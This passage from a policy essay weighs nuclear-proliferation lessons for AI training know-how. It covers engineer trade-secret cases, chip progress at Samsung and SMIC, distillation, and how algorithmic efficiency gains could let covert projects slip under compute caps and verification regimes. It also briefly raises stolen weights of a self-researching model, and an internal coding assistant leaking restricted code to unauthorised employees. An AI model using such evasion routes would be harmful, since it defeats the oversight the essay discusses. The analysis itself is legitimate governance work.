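Xuechen Li was closer than Ding to the kind of expert who worries RAND's specialists. He had a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He helped develop and train its Grok model, and his work gave him access to every part of xAI's technology.

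xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025, after selling about $7 million of company shares. It alleges that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. The company says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document while his lawyer was present. It claims that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, but offers no calculation. These are the allegations of one side in a civil suit, and they concern a move between two Californian companies.

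In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI then withdrew its offer. The trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler notes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI's win against Li weakened its separate case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he took.

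That separate case concerned eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. Lin dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) says the ruling left open whether the employees themselves had stolen anything. In June, she dismissed an amended version for good. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

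Her rulings leave engineers a lot of room to carry knowledge in their heads to new employers. Courts in some American states accept the argument that an engineer who takes a similar job at a rival will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject it because it would effectively ban people from joining competitors, which state policy does not allow. A researcher who copies a code repository creates a record that investigators can find. Telling new colleagues from memory which experiments failed may breach his contract, but it usually leaves no record, so his former employer will have trouble discovering it.

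Even when someone has taken files, it is hard to prove that a rival used them. Beck Reed Riden describes how WeRide, a self-driving car company, did so in 2019. A former WeRide executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the system independently in that time. Tishler thinks it would be harder to make such an inference about language models because every leading company keeps releasing new capabilities. A company's own engineers also can't fully explain how a model comes to do what it does.

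The court record is a biased sample, like the list of known nuclear cases, and it mostly omits people who carried the knowledge in their heads.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

No AI case yet lets anyone judge how much one engineer helped a rival. The career of the Taiwanese chip engineer Liang Mong-song is a better test, because outsiders can take chips apart and see what a factory has become able to make.

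Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, where he was a senior research director. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea, and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him later that year. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets. The case was civil and largely about what he knew, and no court has convicted him of taking documents.

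According to Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine*, TSMC gave the court an analysis that found Samsung's processes had become steadily more like its own over several generations. Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, about half a year before TSMC began production with its comparable process. A few years earlier, Samsung had been well behind.

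Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in October 2017. State funds are among SMIC's biggest shareholders, so in this case a government had a direct interest in what he knew, although SMIC hired him openly. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019. Liang wrote a resignation letter in December 2020 but did not leave. In it, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in three years, work that would take most companies over ten. He was arguing for his own importance, but the analysis firm TechInsights later found 7-nanometre chips from SMIC, including one in a Huawei phone in 2023.

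The rapid progress at both Samsung and SMIC after Liang arrived is hard to dismiss as luck, but both companies also had thousands of engineers, very large budgets and other recruits from TSMC. Samsung had also worked for years in a research alliance with IBM. A company usually recruits someone like Liang after it has decided to spend heavily on catching up, so its later progress also reflects that spending. In 2014, three years before Liang joined SMIC, the Chinese government set a goal of making 14- or 16-nanometre chips in volume by 2020, which SMIC met roughly on time.

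Any estimate based on such a record would be a guess, but it seems plausible that Liang saved each company a year or two. He had much more to offer than Ding because he had spent his career on the problem and could direct large teams with the right equipment.

### What spreads without a courier

Much of the knowledge that a departing researcher could carry is already public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train models with reinforcement learning from human preferences, which later helped turn language models into usable assistants. The leading American companies have since become much more secretive, but Chinese developers have continued to describe their methods in detail.

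A company can also reveal an idea by selling a product based on it. Rivals then know the approach works without spending money to find out. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but said little about its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

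Another route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They need an account with the company that runs the stronger model, but no contact with its staff. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Open models spread capability most directly, because their developers let anyone download the weights. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The figure depends on which tests Epoch uses, and developers may prepare their models for well-known tests. Users don't learn how to train the next model by downloading one, just as Libya didn't learn how to build a centrifuge plant by receiving a finished centrifuge. But a buyer who only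 wants to use a capable model gains little from bribing an engineer if he can download a similar model a few months later.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. So China could assemble a leading AI team mostly from people it had trained itself, although the minority with American experience may have had a disproportionate influence. The study relied on listed affiliations, so it could not track private conversations or identify who had the important ideas.

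DeepSeek's success also depended on resources. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A group with the same recipe but only $5.6 million could not have repeated the work leading up to that run, though the recipe would have let it skip many of the experiments.

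Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one or two years, and that without such leaks they would pull far ahead. The gap has stayed small, but leaks, publication, distillation and independent discovery could explain that equally well, and nobody has documented a leak large enough to account for it.

### When AI systems do part of the research

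AI systems now do some of the work that made these researchers valuable. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate used ratings produced by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies sell these systems and benefit from making them look capable. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of research, since a researcher may spend a week deciding on a ten-line change.

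If the figures are even roughly right, AI models are reducing the value of some kinds of know-how more than others. A company that cannot hire engineers to write training software can increasingly use a model to write it. The ability to judge which experiments deserve thousands of chips is harder to replace, at least for now. Short insights may become more valuable to a thief, because a recipient who hears only the idea could use an AI system to work out the implementation. That would remove part of the protection RAND sees in a recipient's lack of engineering talent, but the recipient would still need compute.

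Automation also creates new ways for knowledge to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal restricted information to employees not authorized to see it. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself. The stolen weights would contain some of the practical skill that companies now must hire people to get, and the thief could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

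## Where the nuclear lesson holds for AI training expertise and where it fails

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies should guard their methods the way governments guard weapons designs. In *Situational Awareness* he compares the secrets of AI training to the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine. He wants researchers to undergo security vetting, work in sealed rooms and accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". His model is Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried in 1939 and 1940 to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing fission research.

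In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works on possible lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover early attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international agencies and safety regulation, but rarely engineers who change employers. They usually compare computer chips to uranium and discuss whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA.

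According to Hatz, critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. She replies that a comparison can teach something even where it fails, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to make comparisons, but it doesn't justify copying any particular policy.

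Even writers who accept the analogy disagree about secrecy. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers, points out that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust countries need to cooperate. Khan's case raises narrower and more practical questions, starting with what a departing researcher can take.

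### How much one person can carry, and for how long

An idea about AI training is at least as easy to carry as a centrifuge design. Stemmler took papers to Baghdad in a bag, but some training secrets can be explained in a conversation. Aschenbrenner compares them to the methods of secretive trading firms. People in that business told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. He adds that these firms keep their secrets anyway, so AI companies could too.

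He estimates that the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. That estimate covers everything American companies might discover between 2024 and the arrival of human-level AI, provided that they kept it to themselves and nobody else found it. At the rate of improvement he assumes, roughly threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up and a hundredfold one about four. An advantage that large would probably consist of many ideas and a lot of code. The nuclear comparison therefore holds for single ideas, and someone who receives a complete recipe, like someone who receives a set of centrifuge drawings, still has to make it work.

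Centrifuge designs stayed useful for decades. In 2007 Iran was filling its plant at Natanz with centrifuges descended from designs Khan had seen in the early 1970s. Parts of an AI training recipe can also stay useful for years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. They include the transformer, from 2017, and byte-pair encoding, a method of splitting text into pieces, which researchers applied to language models in 2016. These methods were public, so they show that a technique can stay useful for eight years, but not that a company could have kept it secret that long.

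A whole training recipe goes out of date faster because companies compete with each other's newest models. If methods improve threefold a year, a company with a two-year-old recipe needs nine times as much computing as its rivals to get the same result. Pakistan's bomb did not need more uranium when URENCO built a better centrifuge. The comparison therefore fails in today's industry on how long know-how stays useful. It would hold much better during an international halt, when a covert project would only have to reach some dangerous level of capability and nobody would be openly improving on the old methods.

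### Who else knows, and who will soon find out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many people have the relevant skills. It was written by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The team counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers for six leading models. Some companies publish no such lists, so the team puts the total at about 5,000, of whom it thinks only hundreds are critical. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

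Those numbers are not far from the 495 Americans who had held a clearance for centrifuge information by late 1966. It is possible to watch a group that small. But 544 of the 2,708 names, one in five, come from the papers on three Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. In 1975 Pakistan had nobody except Khan who had worked on a modern centrifuge. A Chinese company that hires someone from an American rival already has staff who train large models, so the new hire's experience is much less scarce than Khan's was.

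Rivals also rediscover AI methods faster. Kemp found that countries took two years on average to design a simple centrifuge, whereas DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. Because so many well-funded groups are working on the same problems, a researcher who changes jobs probably saves the new employer months, while Khan may have saved Pakistan years.

### Chips, organisation and sponsors

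Hardware controls are more likely to work for AI than they were for centrifuges. Khan's network found workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa that could make many of the parts, but no such workshops could make the best AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the special memory they use, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A list of suppliers like Khan's would be of little use to a country that those few firms refused to supply.

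The advantage shrinks as projects get smaller. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, point out that chips give off no radiation and that the release of a trained model has no real nuclear parallel. The nuclear approach of controlling physical inputs therefore suits the largest training runs, and weakens as smaller runs become useful.

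The need for a capable organisation applies almost unchanged to AI training. Libya had drawings, machines and money, but never enriched any uranium. A government with a training recipe and a warehouse of chips would still need people to prepare data, keep the training run going and notice when the results were wrong. AI systems that write code and run experiments may reduce that need. Khan's buyers had no equivalent, and each had to find or train its own technicians.

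The two cases differ most today in state sponsorship. Khan had a state behind him when he built Kahuta, and all his known customers were governments. An AI researcher needs neither a state sponsor nor government customers, because private companies own the chips and can pay more than most ministries. The difference would narrow during a halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting on conviction. Of these, a state has the best chance of hiding a large cluster, so a researcher who wanted to keep working at scale would probably need a government's protection.

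### Whether the move is legal

The nuclear comparison fails on legality. Khan could not lawfully have taken URENCO's secrets to Pakistan, but a researcher who leaves one Californian AI company for another usually breaks no law, provided they take no files.

The United States has some legal tools that could narrow the difference. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person, even if that person is in the United States. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes furthest, making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

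Extending that last rule to AI would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban imposed before publication, which American courts seldom allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. The courts have never settled whether such a ban is constitutional even for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

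### Two years of better methods under a compute cap

The nuclear lesson would matter most if governments agreed to stop or cap the training of powerful AI. People skilled in that training would then lose their main work, their know-how would no longer go out of date as rivals found better methods, and anyone running a covert project would want exactly that know-how.

The MIRI team's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed ban's threshold. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

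A cap on computing limits capability only while methods stay the same. If methods improve r-fold each year, a result that once took C operations takes C / rᵗ after t years. At threefold a year, two years of undisclosed progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of nine. The 16 chips could then produce in about 80 days what used to take them two years, and a project that once required 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably find, would need about 1,100. At sixfold a year, the factor would be 36, so the 16 chips would need about 20 days and the larger project about 280 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives much the same example, with 10,000 chips falling to about 1,000 in two years.

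Much therefore depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient, and published estimates differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites Ho and colleagues' finding that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 5.3 to 13 months), and an older finding of a doubling every 16 months for image recognition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual pairs of models and gets a median of about tenfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over ten years for large models, but perhaps only 20 times for very small ones.

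The table converts these figures to a common form. The last column assumes the same training time and a method that works equally well on a smaller cluster.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain in two years | Chips needed for a result that first took 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5,500 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019, cited by Kembery | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3,500 |
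| Large language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Doubling every 8.4 months, cited by Kembery | 2.7 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Upper end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6 | 36 | 280 |
| Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Upper end in *The Closing Window* | 60 | 3,600 | 3 |

Several papers take their number from the same study by Ho and colleagues, so the agreement among the middle figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The tenfold median rests on very little data, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the method "quite unreliable". A rate of 60-fold a year for two years would let three chips do the work of 10,000 and make any compute cap pointless, but it is hard to believe such a pace could last.

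An annual average may also describe the process poorly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain for large models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one change, replacing an older design with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Someone who left a company just after a change like that would take far more know-how than the average suggests, and someone who left in a quiet period would take much less.

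### Why research would slow during a halt

Past rates of progress come from an industry with hundreds of thousands of chips and open competition for staff, both of which a halt would remove. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If the pace fell in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would turn a ninefold gain over two years into a gain of only about 25%. The pace would probably fall less than this, because the researchers who carried on might be the most determined and able, and they would no longer duplicate each other's work.

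Researchers would also lose the ability to test their ideas properly. Scher reports that people in the industry say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A covert team could keep coming up with ideas but would struggle to tell which ones would work in large models.

Barnett provides the main evidence against a sharp slowdown. He estimated how much computing was used in the experiments that introduced each innovation on his list. About half would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still require many chips at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances do not depend on large amounts of computing, and suggests that even strict hardware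 controls would not stop progress.

Barnett acknowledges that he counted only the experiments in the published papers. He had no record of earlier failures, and often none of the later work that confirmed an idea in a large model. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, the median computing used per innovation also grew by about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, the level at which the draft agreement bans training. Either discoveries that need little computing are getting rarer or researchers are using more chips because they have them, and a halt would show which explanation is right.

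Progress during a halt would therefore most likely be much slower than threefold a year. A ninefold gain is a more realistic estimate of what companies might already have kept secret when the halt began than of what a small group could discover in the next two years.

### When one engineer would be enough

One engineer could deliver such a gain if it came mostly from a few ideas that already existed and that the covert project could use. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If an unpublished idea of that size existed on the day of the halt, a person who understood it could explain it in an afternoon, and a competent team could probably write the code. The recipient would need to have chips, data and people who had trained smaller models already. The engineer would then be in the same position as Zippe in Virginia, bringing know-how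 to people equipped to use it.

If the same ninefold gain came from improvements of 10% each, it would take about 23 of them. No single employee is likely to know all 23 well enough to reproduce them, and some would depend on a company's own software or on a particular type of chip. The project would have to recruit several people from different parts of the company, or get the code. A project that had never trained a large model would need a team in any case, for the same reasons Libya did. A project that hoped to make new progress after the halt would also need a team, to run the experiments.

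Two years is also a generous estimate of the companies' lead in secret methods. If the lead is closer to four months, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models, it is worth only about 1.4 times as much computing at a threefold yearly efficiency gain, or 1.8 times at a sixfold gain. A covert project would gain more by buying twice as many chips. The lead in methods could be larger than the gap between models, because open models also benefit from distillation.

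### What draft agreements propose for researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. As its title suggests, it concentrated on limiting computing. The MIRI team's draft of 2025 treats research as an equal problem. It would restrict four kinds:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
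- ways of spreading training across many places, outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others do it. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain legal. A companion version, *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It, also covers any research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning.

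The draft's provisions on people read like a response to the Khan case, though it does not mention him. Each country would keep in touch with researchers who work near the forbidden areas. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in their organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could bar them from reporting. The team cites the Moscow centre for former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for keeping experts employed. The draft's articles on research do not ban travel or changing jobs.

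Scher lists 28 possible measures, including cash rewards for informants, automatic review of all code at high-risk organisations, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a covert project. He also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening.

Tracking employment would have been a weak safeguard against Khan, because FDO still counted him as an employee for three months after he went to Pakistan. Interviews and protected informants look more promising. Veerman took his suspicions to the company, and if he had had a protected channel outside it, they might have reached the authorities in 1975.

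### The objections

Many researchers would object to the ban itself. The MIRI team concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defends the ban by arguing that better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on chips. The arithmetic supports that claim, but whether the limits are worth having depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

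Others worry that governments would use the monitoring of scientists for political ends. The team replies that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. This reply will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. It also does little to address the situation of researchers who would be monitored for years because of work that was legal when they did it.

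The scope of the ban is also unclear. The draft leaves the boundary between permitted and prohibited research to a technical body, which could redraw it as the science changed. A researcher making a medical model more efficient might discover something that also made general-purpose models more efficient. The draft provides for confidential reports of such accidental discoveries, but the researcher would have to recognise the discovery's wider use and be willing to report it.

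Small groups would be the hardest to catch. The team admits that work on alternative kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Centrifuge projects can be small too, but enriching enough uranium for a bomb still takes a plant with hundreds or thousands of machines. An idea for an algorithm might leave no physical trace until someone tested it on a large cluster.

Politics may matter more than any of this. The MIRI team itself says no government is ready to sign, but there is some interest in preparing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify restraint.

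The employees' letter was about automated research, which is also the biggest problem for any plan that relies on monitoring people. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. He points out that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring these systems than to monitoring people. But the systems are trivially easy to copy, and a covert project with a good enough copy and the chips to run it would have little need to recruit the researchers the agreement tracks.
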